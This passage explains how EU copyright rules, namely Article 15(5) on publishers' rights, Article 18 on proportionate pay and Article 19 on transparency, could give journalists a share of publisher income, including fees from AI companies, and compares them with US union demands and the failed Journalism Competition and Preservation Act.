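If a publisher received €1 million under Article 15, its writers would get at least €333,000 in Germany but could get as little as €20,000 in Italy. In France the amount depends on how well the union bargains, and journalists at Agence France-Presse described their negotiations as "like pulling teeth".

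Article 15(5) may not cover everything AI companies pay for. The publishers' right lasts about two years after publication, so writers could not use the rule to claim a share of the fee for an old archive. The directive also lets companies copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out. If that exception covers AI training, a publisher that does not opt out may have no training fee to share.

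Article 18 is broader and entitles authors who license or transfer their exclusive rights to "appropriate and proportionate" payment. This could help a freelancer whose contract gives a newspaper everything for one small fee. But the article sets no percentage and leaves the method to each country, and a lump sum can still be lawful in some cases.

Article 19 may be just as useful in practice, because it generally requires companies to tell authors at least once a year how their work has been used and what it has earned. American unions are asking for much the same information about AI deals but are not getting it.

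The United States could adopt a rule like Article 15(5) without changing who owns staff articles, since the rule only gives journalists a share of the income. The NewsGuild backed the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, a bill to let publishers bargain jointly with technology platforms, only when it directed 70 per cent of the revenue to journalists. Congress did not pass the bill.
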